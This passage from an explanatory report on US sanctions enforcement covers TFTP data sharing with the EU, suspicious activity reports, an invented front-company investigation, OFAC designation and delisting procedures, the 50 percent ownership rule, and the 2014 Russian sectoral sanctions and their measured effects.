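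The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) gives the most detailed account of how this works, covering December 2018 to November 2021. Treasury normally requests data once a month, specifying types of message and regions. OFAC's director authorises each request, and Europol checks that it is as narrow as possible. Europol verified all 33 requests in this period, usually within two days, and never had to ask for more information. Treasury had improved its paperwork at Europol's urging, which may explain this. But Europol also receives almost half the programme's leads, so it has an interest in the data continuing to arrive.

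The messages go into a database that is not connected to any other. Before searching it, an analyst must enter information that links the subject to terrorism. Three overseers appointed by SWIFT and one appointed by the Commission can question a search or block it. They checked all 29,807 searches, most of them as they happened and all within one working day. They questioned 697 and blocked 114 for being too broad. The EU reviewers examined a sample of 20 searches and found no breach. Because that sample is small, the evidence that the safeguards work comes mainly from the overseers.

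European authorities asked for 508 searches. Treasury did not process 44 of the requests because they did not show enough of a link to terrorism. Of the other 464 requests, 262 produced 47,845 leads in total and 202 found nothing, which can itself suggest that a suspect is avoiding banks. The United States volunteered another 10,884 leads. Each lead summarizes one relevant transaction, and a single report contained 507 of them, so these totals are less impressive than they sound. The same caution applies to the jump from 8,998 leads to 70,991 in 2016–2018, when EU Reporter says the numbers "soared".

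The programme's value is harder to measure. The Commission says it played an important role in investigating the Vienna terrorist attack and filled in missing links in several networks. But Treasury supplied many of the examples, and nobody has shown how the investigations would have gone without the data. European governments reported through Europol that 15 of the responses had given them significant leads. The true number could be much higher, since Treasury complains that it often gets no feedback. The US federal privacy board reviewed the programme and concluded in 2020 that it was valuable and protected privacy appropriately, though the board's staff recommended better written guidance and more privacy experts.

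European critics can object that most people in the database have nothing to do with terrorism. The reply is that analysts see only what a justified search brings up, and Treasury deletes the rest within five years. However, messages that an analyst opens for a few seconds and dismisses have no fixed deletion date, and the reviewers got no assurance that Treasury ever deletes them. Treasury was working on a system change to fix this. Europeans can ask whether Treasury has respected their rights, but they will not learn from the answer whether their payments are in the database. By the end of 2021, Treasury had received no such request from a European data protection authority.

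The agreement also bars investigators from presenting leads directly in a criminal trial and requires them to find the evidence again by other means. It allows the data to be used only to fight terrorism, so a government that wanted to use the data to enforce an AI agreement would need new terms from the EU.

### From one payment to a front company and its owner

The following invented case uses the sources described above. A New York bank handles a $400,000 payment from a Hong Kong company to a German maker of precision bearings. The Hong Kong company is four months old, and its papers describe it as a frozen-fish wholesaler. The bank files a SAR. At this point the records prove that the payment happened and that the company's description of its business is odd.

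An OFAC investigator searches for the company's address and finds a SAR about a second Hong Kong company, which bought from the same manufacturer. The shared address is weak evidence of a link, because agents who set up companies may register hundreds of them at one office. But the two companies also gave their banks the same mobile number, so the investigator infers that one person runs both, although the number could belong to the agent.

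OFAC then subpoenas the New York bank. Its records show nine purchases, and a few days before each one, a trading company in Dubai sent slightly more than the price of the bearings. OFAC can infer from the amounts and dates that the Dubai company was the real buyer. The inference is strong because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the same pattern nine times.

Hong Kong's company register lists a 24-year-old as the owner of both companies. She is also a director of thirty others, so she is probably a nominee, someone who lends her name for a fee. FinCEN asks its counterpart in the United Arab Emirates about the Dubai company and learns that an Iranian businessman owns 60 percent of it. This is good evidence of ownership if the Emirati records are accurate. FinCEN may need its counterpart's consent before anyone uses the answer as evidence.

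Shipping records show that the bearings reached a warehouse in Dubai, and that a container left the same warehouse for Iran a week later. Nobody saw inside the container, so the businessman could have sold the bearings locally and shipped something else. If OIA has an intercepted message in which he promises the bearings to a missile factory, that would remove most of the doubt.

OFAC now has several possible targets. The businessman is the obvious one, and listing him would also block the Dubai company under the 50 percent rule. It would not automatically block the Hong Kong companies if the nominee is their real legal owner, because the rule depends on ownership, not control. OFAC would need to name them so that banks' software could catch them. The nominee is a harder case, since she may not have known what the companies bought. The German manufacturer may also have been deceived. OFAC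 would still have to decide whether the file meets the legal standard for a listing. Even a listing may not stop the trade for long, because the businessman can have another Hong Kong company set up within days.

### Paying insiders to come forward

An employee of the Dubai company could have told OFAC in an afternoon what the investigator took months to infer. National Law Review's *FinCEN's April 1, 2026 NPRM (Notice of Proposed Rulemaking)* argues that financial reports reveal little about intent, and banks are unlikely to report that their own managers suppressed a SAR. In 2021 Congress set up rewards for people who report money-laundering violations, and in 2022 it extended them to sanctions violations, according to Constantine Cannon's *FinCEN Moves Another Step Closer to Issuing Its First Award* (2026). FinCEN had not paid any of these rewards by April 2026.

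On 30 March 2026, FinCEN proposed detailed rules for rewarding and protecting whistleblowers. A successful whistleblower would generally get 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, if those penalties exceed $1 million, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections*. People who learned of the violation through compliance or audit work would generally have to wait 120 days before going to FinCEN. Subject to Inquiry's *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) explains that awards would come from a $300 million fund replenished by penalties, and that foreigners could claim them. FinCEN could also pass tips to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and to foreign police, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

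FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips in fiscal 2025, compared with 4.8 million SARs, although one insider may be as useful as thousands of routine reports. It is now looking for informants abroad. FinCEN's *Program Updates* lists translations of an appeal for tips about Iranian finance, added in October 2026 in seven languages, including Farsi, Arabic and Mandarin. Under the award's design, an informant at a large bank that broke the rules could become rich, while a clerk who exposes a front company might get nothing if the tip leads to a listing but no penalty.

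### Whether banks should report less

Critics of the SAR system object that it puts many innocent people under suspicion. This is partly because lawful companies far outnumber fronts. Suppose 100 of a million companies are fronts, and a bank's software flags 99 percent of fronts but also 1 percent of lawful companies. It will flag 99 fronts and 9,999 lawful companies, so about 99 in every 100 alerts will be false. Bank staff can weed out many of these before filing, but they have good reason to file when in doubt. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, including against TD Bank, and the law protects banks from being sued for reporting a harmless customer in good faith. The customer cannot correct the report because the bank is not allowed to reveal that it exists.

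Defenders reply that a SAR does not freeze assets and that investigators look for confirmation elsewhere. They could also cite a FinCEN survey in which 91 percent of users said the data had revealed something they did not know. But only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The respondents were also people who search the data, not the people harmed by false reports.

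In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. FinCEN accepts that a bank cannot detect every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, and its proposal would require federal bank regulators to consult the agency before taking significant enforcement action. In late October the rule was still a proposal, and people disagreed about whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker, as Haque reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026). The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal does not revise the suspicious activity report or make agencies more open about how they use the reports. Unless banks know how the reports are used, they will struggle to tell which ones they could safely stop filing.

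Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that he was also working on higher reporting thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known a customer. Banks would then report fewer ordinary customers, and investigators would probably lose little information in cases like the one above, where the company was new and the payments were large. But an old company with an established bank account would become more valuable to someone evading sanctions.

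Other planned sources of data have been delayed or dropped. FinCEN says investment advisers will not have to file SARs until January 2028 at the earliest. On 6 November 2026, it withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments and to cover cryptocurrency, according to Keely's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (2026). The plan would have added records of a huge number of family remittances, and it might also have helped investigators trace terrorist cells, which can operate on small sums.

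## Building and defending a designation

To freeze the property of the Iranian businessman in the invented case, OFAC needs more than its file, which would persuade most readers that he was buying missile parts. An official must find that he meets a criterion in an executive order, and OFAC must record the reasons well enough to defend them in court. It must also clear the decision with other agencies and publish his name in a form that banks can use.

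### Fitting the evidence to an order

An investigator would probably start with Executive Order 13382, which President Bush signed in 2005 to target people who spread weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. OFAC could try to show that the businessman's purchases materially contributed to a missile programme, but it would need good evidence of what the bearings were for. If OFAC has already blocked the missile factory under the same order, it only has to show that he supplied the factory. Each listing can therefore make the next one easier, and OFAC often names a central figure before working outwards to suppliers, agents and front companies.

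Some criteria require much less proof. *Axel Diegelmann, et al. v. Janet Yellen, et al* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerns two men whom OFAC listed, along with several of their companies, for operating in Russia's metals and mining sector. Under a criterion like that, an investigator has to prove what business someone is in but doesn't have to connect the business to a weapon.

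A person who meets a criterion may still stay off the list. US policy drives the process, OFAC officials told auditors, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024). OFAC discusses candidates with Treasury's leaders and at meetings hosted by National Security Council staff, where agencies consider whether a listing would help and what damage it might do. A "target matrix" summarises the candidates and rates the likely impact of sanctions on each as low, moderate or high.

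### The evidentiary memorandum

The main document in the file is the evidentiary memorandum, in which the investigator sets out the facts and attaches supporting exhibits. In the businessman's case, it would have to establish that the man in the Emirati company records is the man OFAC means to list, that his company paid for the bearings, and that the bearings went to the factory. The records support the first two points fairly well, but the third is doubtful without the intercepted message.

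The investigator needs "reason to believe" that the target meets the criterion. This standard is far lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires, and lawyers generally read it as lower than "more likely than not". OFAC could probably list the businessman without the intercept, since the regular payments and the shipment to Iran are also evidence that he meets the criterion.

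The memorandum can draw on other US agencies, foreign governments, UN expert panels and the press, according to OFAC guidance summarised by ACSS (2017), an association of sanctions specialists. Open sources are easier to disclose than classified ones but can be wrong. Five newspaper articles that repeat one anonymous claim are no stronger evidence than a single article, so an investigator has to trace each claim to its origin.

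Defenders of the low standard point out that targets hide their dealings and can move money in minutes, and that OFAC can reverse a freeze later. But a freeze can last for years and ruin a business that no court has found guilty of anything. Allen (2024), in *Due Process Boundaries of U.S. Economic Sanctions*, warns that the scale of OFAC's programmes, combined with their frequent lack of transparency, may raise human rights concerns. A low standard of proof also makes it more important that people check the memorandum carefully before anyone signs it.

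### Who has to agree

OFAC's managers and lawyers review the package first. The Justice Department then normally reviews the legal case, and the State Department considers the foreign policy implications. OIA works with the other intelligence agencies to protect their sources. When everyone has cleared the package, OFAC and State may alert friendly governments shortly before the announcement. OFAC's director makes the final check and signs a blocking memorandum, although the Treasury Secretary sometimes gives the final approval.

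Drug cases involve more agencies. The Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act of 1999 requires Treasury to consult the Justice, State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, according to *Treasury Reports Some Results from Designating Drug Kingpins* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. OFAC seeks their agreement to each designation, and an agency with an informant inside a cartel may have good reason to ask for a delay. OFAC still designated more than 2,000 traffickers and supporters between 2000 and 2019, with yearly totals ranging from 7 in 2003 to 297 in 2010.

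The inspector general's auditors examined 81 decisions that OFAC made in its Russia programme between July 2017 and April 2018. Twelve were on requests for removal. Of the other 69 decisions, 44 led to a designation and 25 did not, so OFAC does turn candidates down, though the totals do not show whether it did so because of weak evidence or policy. The auditors found that the right officials had approved the decisions, but some files lacked signatures, records of review or other required documents. OFAC's procedures did not require a supervisor to check that a file was complete. These gaps could hurt OFAC in a lawsuit, because it defends a designation with the memorandum and its exhibits. OFAC promised a checklist and a new case system. The audit predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which OFAC greatly expanded the programme.

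### Publishing a name that banks can use

OFAC gives the target no warning, because the target could use the time to empty its accounts. It adds the name to the SDN List on its website, issues a press release and later publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If a sudden cut-off would hurt customers or suppliers, OFAC can issue a licence that gives them time to wind down their dealings with the target.

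OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026), published on 23 November, shows the information a bank receives. The entry for Berkeley Trading LLC, a company in Dubai, gives its office address, website, founding date, trade licence, chamber of commerce number and registration number. A tag identifies the executive order, and a note warns of secondary sanctions. The entries for all eight people listed that day give a date and place of birth, and seven give a national identity number. Their names also appear in Arabic script, and two have alternative spellings (Fashki and Feshki), because software that searches for one spelling may miss the other.

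The entry is for the bank's software, and the press release explains the accusation to everyone else. That day's release described Iranian "shadow banking networks". Most outsiders will never see another account of the evidence, and the release's writers have an interest in making the case sound strong.

OFAC sometimes gets the identity wrong. In January 2021 it listed an Italian trader, Alessandro Bazzoni, over Venezuelan oil, and wrongly listed two small businesses in Italy as his. One belonged to a restaurant owner in Verona with the same name. OFAC removed both businesses about ten weeks later. A name and a nationality were evidently not enough to tell the men apart. Checking a date of birth or tax number against the company register could have prevented the mistake.

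Entries with too little identifying information cause problems long after publication. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, OFAC removed 84 people and entities from the list in July 2026, some because they were dead, defunct or too poorly described for banks to screen effectively. OFAC also added identifying details to 22 entries and resolved 18 sets of duplicates.

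A customer whose money a bank has frozen by mistake is not on the sanctions list, so he cannot ask to be removed from it. He has to apply for the money's release under a separate procedure for property blocked in error. OFAC expects about 9,700 applications a year to release blocked funds, according to its paperwork filing *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*, but the filing does not separate mistakes from other cases.

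### How judges review the evidence

A designation is a final agency action, so a listed person can challenge it in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* notes. The judge reviews the record OFAC relied on rather than holding a new trial. The decision must be upheld if OFAC followed the law, reasoned sensibly and had substantial evidence, meaning evidence a reasonable person could accept as adequate, even if the judge would have weighed that evidence differently. IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone.

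OFAC usually wins on these terms. In December 2001 it listed the Holy Land Foundation of Texas, then the largest Muslim charity in the United States, for supporting Hamas. The foundation replied that it gave humanitarian aid. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the listing in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, and accepted that OFAC could rely on intelligence and hearsay. OFAC did not have to trace a donation to an attack, because support for a blocked organisation was itself a ground for listing. The first criminal trial ended in 2007 without a conviction. A second jury convicted the foundation and five of its leaders in 2008, almost seven years after OFAC had frozen its money.

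The Oregon branch of Al Haramain, a Saudi charity, had more success challenging OFAC's procedure. OFAC froze its assets in February 2004 and designated it that September. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the designation in a ruling issued in 2011 and amended in 2012, but found that OFAC had violated the charity's right to due process. OFAC had not given adequate notice of its reasons, and it had used classified evidence without trying to reduce the unfairness, for example by writing an unclassified summary or showing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance. This helped the charity little, because the judges concluded that better disclosure would not have changed the result. They also held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an organisation inside the United States. A foreigner with few American ties may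 be unable to claim the same constitutional protection.

*Abdul Waked Fares, et al v. John Smith, et al* tested how much OFAC must disclose. The plaintiffs argued that it should drop the designations or produce all its evidence, or at least reveal something about its informants. In 2018 the appeals court in Washington held that the unclassified summaries they had received were enough for them to understand the accusation and answer it. But without knowing who had accused them, they could hardly show that an informant was a business rival or had been paid to lie. A judge can look for such problems in the secret record, but without anyone opposing the government there to point them out.

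### Tornado Cash and the limits of "property"

OFAC is more vulnerable to arguments about what the statute means. Tornado Cash mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that act automatically when someone sends them money. Some are immutable, meaning that nobody can alter or delete them, not even the people who wrote them. OFAC put Tornado Cash on the SDN List in 2022 because North Korean hackers, among others, had used it to launder money. The listing included wallet addresses and the service's website, and six users sued, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024).

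The trial court sided with OFAC. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the court gave "heightened deference" to OFAC's definition of property and found that the organisation behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they earned it revenue. By the time of the appeal, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit reversed. IEEPA lets the President block property, and the judges held that the immutable contracts are not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024).

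OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025. The Fifth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the judges remarked that Congress might update the statute. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that the ruling also left intact most of the Justice Department's power to prosecute people. In August 2025 a jury convicted co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charge of conspiring to violate sanctions. OFAC can still list a programmer or block a wallet that somebody controls, but its claim to authority over software that keeps running without an owner is much weaker.

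### The 50 percent rule, with numbers

OFAC needs no new memorandum to block an ordinary company that a blocked person owns. In February 2008, it announced that it would treat a company as blocked if a blocked person owned at least half of it, directly or indirectly. At first, OFAC told companies informally that they did not have to add up the stakes of several blocked owners, according to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*. Two blocked partners could therefore each own 49 percent of a company without the rule applying. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* closed this gap on 13 August 2014 by adding blocked owners' shares together.

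Indirect stakes are harder to count. Suppose blocked person X owns 50 percent of company A and 10 percent of company B, and A owns 40 percent of B. Because X owns half of A, A is also a blocked person, and its 40 percent of B counts in full. Together, X and A own 50 percent of B, so B is blocked too, even though X's economic interest in B is only 30 percent (20 percent through A and 10 percent directly).

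If X's stake in A falls to 49 percent, A is no longer blocked, and its shares in B no longer count toward the total. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that the stakes of such a company are disregarded, not divided among its owners. Only X's own 10 percent counts, so B is not blocked either, although X's economic interest in B has fallen by less than half a percentage point.

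| Who owns what | Blocked share of B | X's economic interest in B | Is B blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | 40% + 10% = 50% | 30% | Yes |
| X owns 49% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | 10% | 29.6% | No |
| X owns 49% of A and 49% of C; A and C each own 50% of B | 0% | 49% | No |

In the last case, B would be outside the rule even though X would receive almost half of B's profits. A bank therefore has to check each company in the chain, starting with the one closest to the blocked owner, rather than calculate the blocked person's share of a company's profits.

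### Selling down to 49 percent

In most US programmes the rule has no control test. If a blocked person owned 49 percent of a company, appointed its whole board and ran it every day, the company would not be blocked automatically. The 2014 guidance recommends caution with such companies and notes that US persons may not deal with the blocked person, even through an intermediary. In a few programmes, such as the one on Cuba, control can be enough to block a company that is not listed. The EU and the United Kingdom also consider who controls a company. The US Commerce Department has drawn up its own ownership rule for export controls.

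The businessman in the invented case owns 60 percent of his Dubai company. If he sells an 11 percent stake to an independent buyer, and the whole transaction takes place outside the United States, the company is no longer blocked, even if he stays on as manager. Nobody has to ask OFAC. But OFAC does not recognise a transfer of shares held in the United States or by a US person unless it has authorised the transfer.

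If a blocked person "sells" his shares in a company to his wife but goes on making the decisions, OFAC may treat the sale as a sham. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (31 March 2026) warns that a blocked person who gives up property only on paper still has an interest in it. Warning signs include a price far from market value, a buyer who is a relative or knows nothing about the business, and a transfer close to the date of the listing. The Russian oligarch Vladimir Potanin, for example, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, one for each of his minor children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks. It designated the company and the foundations in June 2024.

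Lawyers complain that the guidance makes a clear rule uncertain. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a benefit of the 50 percent rule is its bright line, and Davis Polk's *OFAC Guidance on Sham Transactions Erodes Fifty Percent Rule* states the objection in its title. OFAC replies that it is only explaining existing law, and that the warning signs matter where there is information that a blocked person used to own the property. That limits the burden, but a bank still has to judge whether a sale was genuine, and OFAC says no combination of signs settles the question.

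OFAC penalizes firms most heavily when they knew they were dealing with a sanctioned person. In June 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, almost $216 million for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment and failing to comply with a subpoena. The firm had dealt with the oligarch's nephew, knowing that he was a proxy for his uncle.

### Getting off the list

OFAC's *Reconsideration Request Form* sets out two grounds on which a listed person can ask for reconsideration. He can argue that there was never a sufficient basis for the listing, perhaps because OFAC had the wrong man or he had already left the job that made him a target. Or he can show that circumstances have changed since then because he has resigned, closed the company or stopped the conduct. He may also propose further steps, but these do not replace proof that circumstances have changed.

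Petitioners must list five years of addresses, jobs and sources of income on the form, along with bank accounts, property, legal proceedings and any contact with other listed people. OFAC warns in its paperwork filing that it may use reports in this collection for designations and penalties. Petitioners who answer honestly could therefore help OFAC find their business partners, but lying could lead to denial or prosecution. This may discourage petitions from people who have broken with a network but fear those still in it.

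A blocked person seeking delisting may also need a lawyer, and an American lawyer needs a licence to represent him. Some sanctions programmes have a general licence that covers delisting work. In the others, the lawyer must apply to OFAC for a specific licence, according to Chambers.

Delays have been a common complaint. In 2017 OFAC told petitioners to expect a first questionnaire within 90 days and possibly several more, with no date for a decision. Petitions mostly arrived by email, in no standard order, and officials had to write back to ask for missing facts. OFAC proposed an online portal in June 2025 and issued a further notice in February 2026, taking comments until 27 March, according to PRIA's *Treasury's OFAC Goes Digital* (2026). OFAC launched the portal on 29 June (OFAC 2026). It asks for basic information at the start, and OFAC expects to receive about 300 petitions a year through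 it.

Petitioners can also use the portal to request a "courtesy document", a redacted list of the unclassified sources behind the listing, but it does not include the evidence itself. One commenter on the plan wanted OFAC to provide the exhibits at the outset, let petitioners track their cases, and publish statistics on outcomes and workload. OFAC made the steps clearer and allowed people to upload documents, but said that technology and budget limits kept it from adopting some suggestions, including a way to track several petitions. The legal test has not changed, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *From Designation to Delisting* (2026) stresses, and the petitioner must still make the case for removal. OFAC's *FAQ 1261* adds that anyone who tries again after a denial needs new arguments or evidence.

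In larger cases, OFAC may negotiate the terms of removal. *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.807*, an annotated guide to the delisting regulation, mentions written terms for the payments group PacNet and the Russian companies EN+ and Rusal. Such an agreement lets OFAC state in advance what a company must do, so its owners can weigh reform against staying on the list.

Adam Szubin, then OFAC's director, said in 2014 that the goal of sanctions was to change behaviour and that OFAC tried to reward people who had changed, as quoted in Sanction Law's *OFAC Issues FAQs on Delisting Petitions*. A trader who expects to stay on the list whatever he does has no reason to give up the business that put him there, and may as well spend his money on better front companies. But if OFAC removes people too readily, a target can stage a resignation and continue the business through a friend.

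OFAC has said that it removes hundreds of names each year, according to the Charity & Security Network. That total is weak evidence that sanctions change behaviour, because it can include dead people and defunct companies, as the 84 removals in July 2026 did. A target judging whether removal is a credible prospect would want to know how many petitioners got off the list after changing their conduct and how long they waited. His prospects also depend on why OFAC listed him. A minister can resign and a supplier can stop selling, but someone listed as the close relative of a blocked person may have no conduct to change.

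## Limiting the pressure on a large economy with sectoral sanctions

In 2014, the US government wanted to put pressure on Russia, which had annexed Crimea that March and was supporting an insurgency in eastern Ukraine. But blocking Sberbank, which held about a quarter of Russia's banking assets, would have cost people in America and Europe a great deal, whereas blocking a bearings trader in Dubai costs them very little. If OFAC had put Sberbank on the SDN List, the bank's American lenders could not have collected their loans without a licence, and New York banks would have had to freeze dollar payments made by its ordinary customers.

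Other large Russian firms posed similar problems. VEB, the state development bank, handled repayment of the government's foreign debts, so blocking it could have caused missed payments to Western creditors. Rosneft was the country's largest oil company, and Europe depended on Russia for much of its gas. *Statement of Treasury Secretary Jacob J. Lew* (2014) described the aim as increasing pressure on the Russian government "while minimizing costs to the global economy". Treasury therefore let the big banks and energy firms keep making payments but restricted their long-term borrowing.

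### The order and its four directives

President Obama signed Executive Order 13662 on 20 March 2014. It let the Treasury Secretary choose sectors of the Russian economy, such as financial services, energy, mining, engineering or defence, and sanction firms that operated in them. Gibson Dunn (2015), a law firm, notes that the sectors did not need any link to the disruption in Ukraine. This made the evidence easy to gather, since it is public knowledge that Sberbank, for example, is a Russian bank, and the hard part was deciding how much to forbid.

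OFAC wrote those limits into directives in consultation with the State Department and put the covered firms on the Sectoral Sanctions Identifications List. The first four firms, listed on 16 July 2014, were the banks Gazprombank and VEB and the energy companies Novatek and Rosneft. U.S. Treasury's *Announcement of Treasury Sanctions on Entities Within the Financial Services and Energy* (2014) explains that the step would close the "medium- and long-term U.S. dollar lending window" to the two banks without blocking their property. Treasury did block the property of eight Russian arms makers the same day.

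In September Treasury added Sberbank, shortened the maximum term of permitted loans to banks, and issued two more directives. In August 2017, when many members of Congress feared that President Trump would relax the limits, Congress tightened them again with the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act.

| Directive | Whom it covered in September 2014 | Forbidden from July 2014 | Forbidden from 12 September 2014 | After the 2017 statute |
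|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six state-controlled banks | New debt over 90 days; new shares | New debt over 30 days; new shares | New debt over 14 days; new shares |
| 2 | Novatek, Rosneft, Gazprom Neft, Transneft | New debt over 90 days | No change | New debt over 60 days |
| 3 | Rostec, a defence conglomerate | – | New debt over 30 days | No change |
| 4 | Gazprom, Gazprom Neft, Lukoil, Surgutneftegas, Rosneft | – | Goods, technology and most services for deepwater, Arctic offshore and shale oil projects in Russia | Also some new projects abroad |

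The shorter debt limits of 2017 applied only to debt issued on or after 28 November that year. An American could therefore lend to a listed bank for 30 days on 27 November but not on the 28th. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations, still showed the 60-day limit for energy firms in February 2026.

Directive 4 targeted oil that Russia hoped to produce years later. U.S. Treasury's *OFAC Announcement of Expanded Treasury Sanctions within the Russian Financial Services, Energy* (2014) says that Russian firms relied heavily on Western technology for these difficult projects, and that the measure would not interfere with current supplies. The directive exempted financial services, so an American bank could process payments for a Rosneft well in the Arctic that an American company could not drill. OFAC's *Directive 4 (as Amended on October 31, 2017) under Executive Order 13662* (2017)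 also covers projects anywhere in the world that began on or after 29 January 2018, if a company subject to the directive owns at least 33 percent or holds a majority of the votes.

### A bank that can make payments but cannot refinance a bond

Suppose a Russian state bank sold a $1 billion bond in April 2013, due in April 2018, mostly to American investment funds. OFAC then put the bank under Directive 1 in July 2014.

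That month, one of the bank's customers buys $2 million of machinery from a Turkish supplier. The payment goes through the bank's correspondent account in New York, as it would have before 2014. American banks may keep such accounts open and clear dollars for listed banks, according to OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions*, a set of answers to questions about the directives. The bank may also repay its American bondholders, because it issued the bond before OFAC listed the bank. The funds that hold the bond have been free to trade it among themselves until repayment.

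A large Russian state bank would normally repay an old bond by selling a new one, but Americans may no longer buy its new debt unless it falls due within 14 days. The bank could look for buyers in Singapore, but a New York bank may not clear their dollar payments, because that would help finance the forbidden debt. The EU also bans buying new debt of more than 30 days from such banks.

The bank can still borrow the $1 billion from Americans for 14 days at a time, but it would need 26 such loans to cover a year. OFAC allows such a series only if the borrower repays each loan in full before it receives the next and the lender remains free to refuse another. The bank would have to find $1 billion every two weeks, and it could fall short if one lender refused. It would probably use its own dollar deposits or ask the Russian central bank for help instead.

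Older contracts could reduce the sanction's effect. If an American lender had agreed before July 2014 to make the bank a long-term loan, the bank could still draw the money in 2018, provided nobody had changed the terms. The sanction therefore reaches its full effect only as old debts mature and old credit lines run out.

These rules are harder for American banks to apply than a block is. When software finds a name on the SDN List, staff need only confirm that they have the right person. When it finds a sectoral listing, they must also work out who is borrowing, for how long, and when the parties agreed the terms. For example, a letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller. If the listed firm is the seller, Americans may handle the letter whatever its payment term, but if the firm is the buyer, a letter with too long a term counts as a forbidden loan to it. Letting a listed firm pay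 its bill late also counts as lending, even if no interest is charged. An institution that wanted to copy these sanctions would need staff who know how companies borrow, and a way to answer banks' questions quickly.

### What the sanctions cost Russian firms

The price of oil, Russia's main export, collapsed in the second half of 2014. In a simple before-and-after comparison, losses caused by the price drop would look like effects of sanctions. Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, avoided this problem by comparing sanctioned firms with others in the same country and line of business. A fall in oil prices hurts all oil producers, so a gap that opens between sanctioned and unsanctioned producers must have some other cause.

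Researchers identified 584 targets of American and European sanctions between March 2014 and December 2016 and found 545 of them in a commercial database. They added 2,392 subsidiaries and about 78,000 peers, and followed all of them from 2012 to 2016. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how much a firm changed after sanctions began and subtracts the change at its peers over the same years.

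On average, sanctions reduced a firm's revenue by roughly a quarter relative to its peers (a fall of 0.30 in log revenue). Its assets fell by about half and its workforce by about a third. It was also about 3 percentage points more likely to close or otherwise become inactive.

These effects are large, but they do not measure the effect of the directives alone. The average combines firms under sectoral sanctions with blocked firms and companies linked to blocked people, and it gives a small company cut off from dollars altogether the same weight as Rosneft. Ahn and Ludema warn that many of Russia's largest companies faced only sectoral sanctions, which the designers did not intend to do much immediate damage.

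The comparison with peers could also understate or overstate the harm to Russia. If foreign lenders avoided every Russian bank, unlisted banks suffered too, and the method misses that harm. Ahn and Ludema cite a study by Stone of the 11 largest Russian energy firms and banks, which found that sanctions news hurt asset prices across the targeted sectors, with no significant difference between targeted and untargeted firms. But if customers moved from listed firms to unlisted ones, the gap between them would exaggerate the loss to Russia as a whole. The sanctioned firms were also far larger, with average revenue of about $700 million against $11 million for their peers, and large firms might have fared differently after 2014 even without sanctions.

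The 50 percent rule did not cover subsidiaries in which a sanctioned company held only a minority stake, but they suffered about as much as those the company controlled. Selling down to 49 percent evidently gave little protection in this period, perhaps because business partners avoided these subsidiaries anyway.

The Russian government protected some of its most important companies. Ahn and Ludema compiled a list of 374 "strategic" firms from official Russian lists, and the 40 under sanctions did much better than other sanctioned firms. About a month after the United States blocked Bank Rossiya, for instance, the bank received the sole contract to service Russia's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. VTB asked the state for $5.4 billion in capital to offset its losses. This help moved the cost of sanctions from the companies to the state and, according to a later version of *The sword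 and the shield*, added substantially to the total cost that the sanctions imposed on the regime.

Estimates for the whole economy are much smaller. Ahn and Ludema report that the International Monetary Fund forecast in 2015 that sanctions could reduce Russian output by about 1 to 1.5 percent. That figure came from a general economic model, not from direct measurement. Most of the studies they review attribute far more of Russia's weakness after 2014 to the oil price than to sanctions. A modest national loss is compatible with heavy losses at the average target, because the biggest targets faced the mildest measures. Treasury had planned for roughly this outcome, since a financial collapse in Russia would have hurt Russia's trading partners.

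### Room to escalate or time to prepare

Supporters of the 2014 approach argue that a government should keep some sanctions in reserve. Treasury said in July and September that it could go further if Russia did not de-escalate. If OFAC had blocked Sberbank and Rosneft at the start, it would have had much less left to threaten, and Russia would have had less reason to stop.

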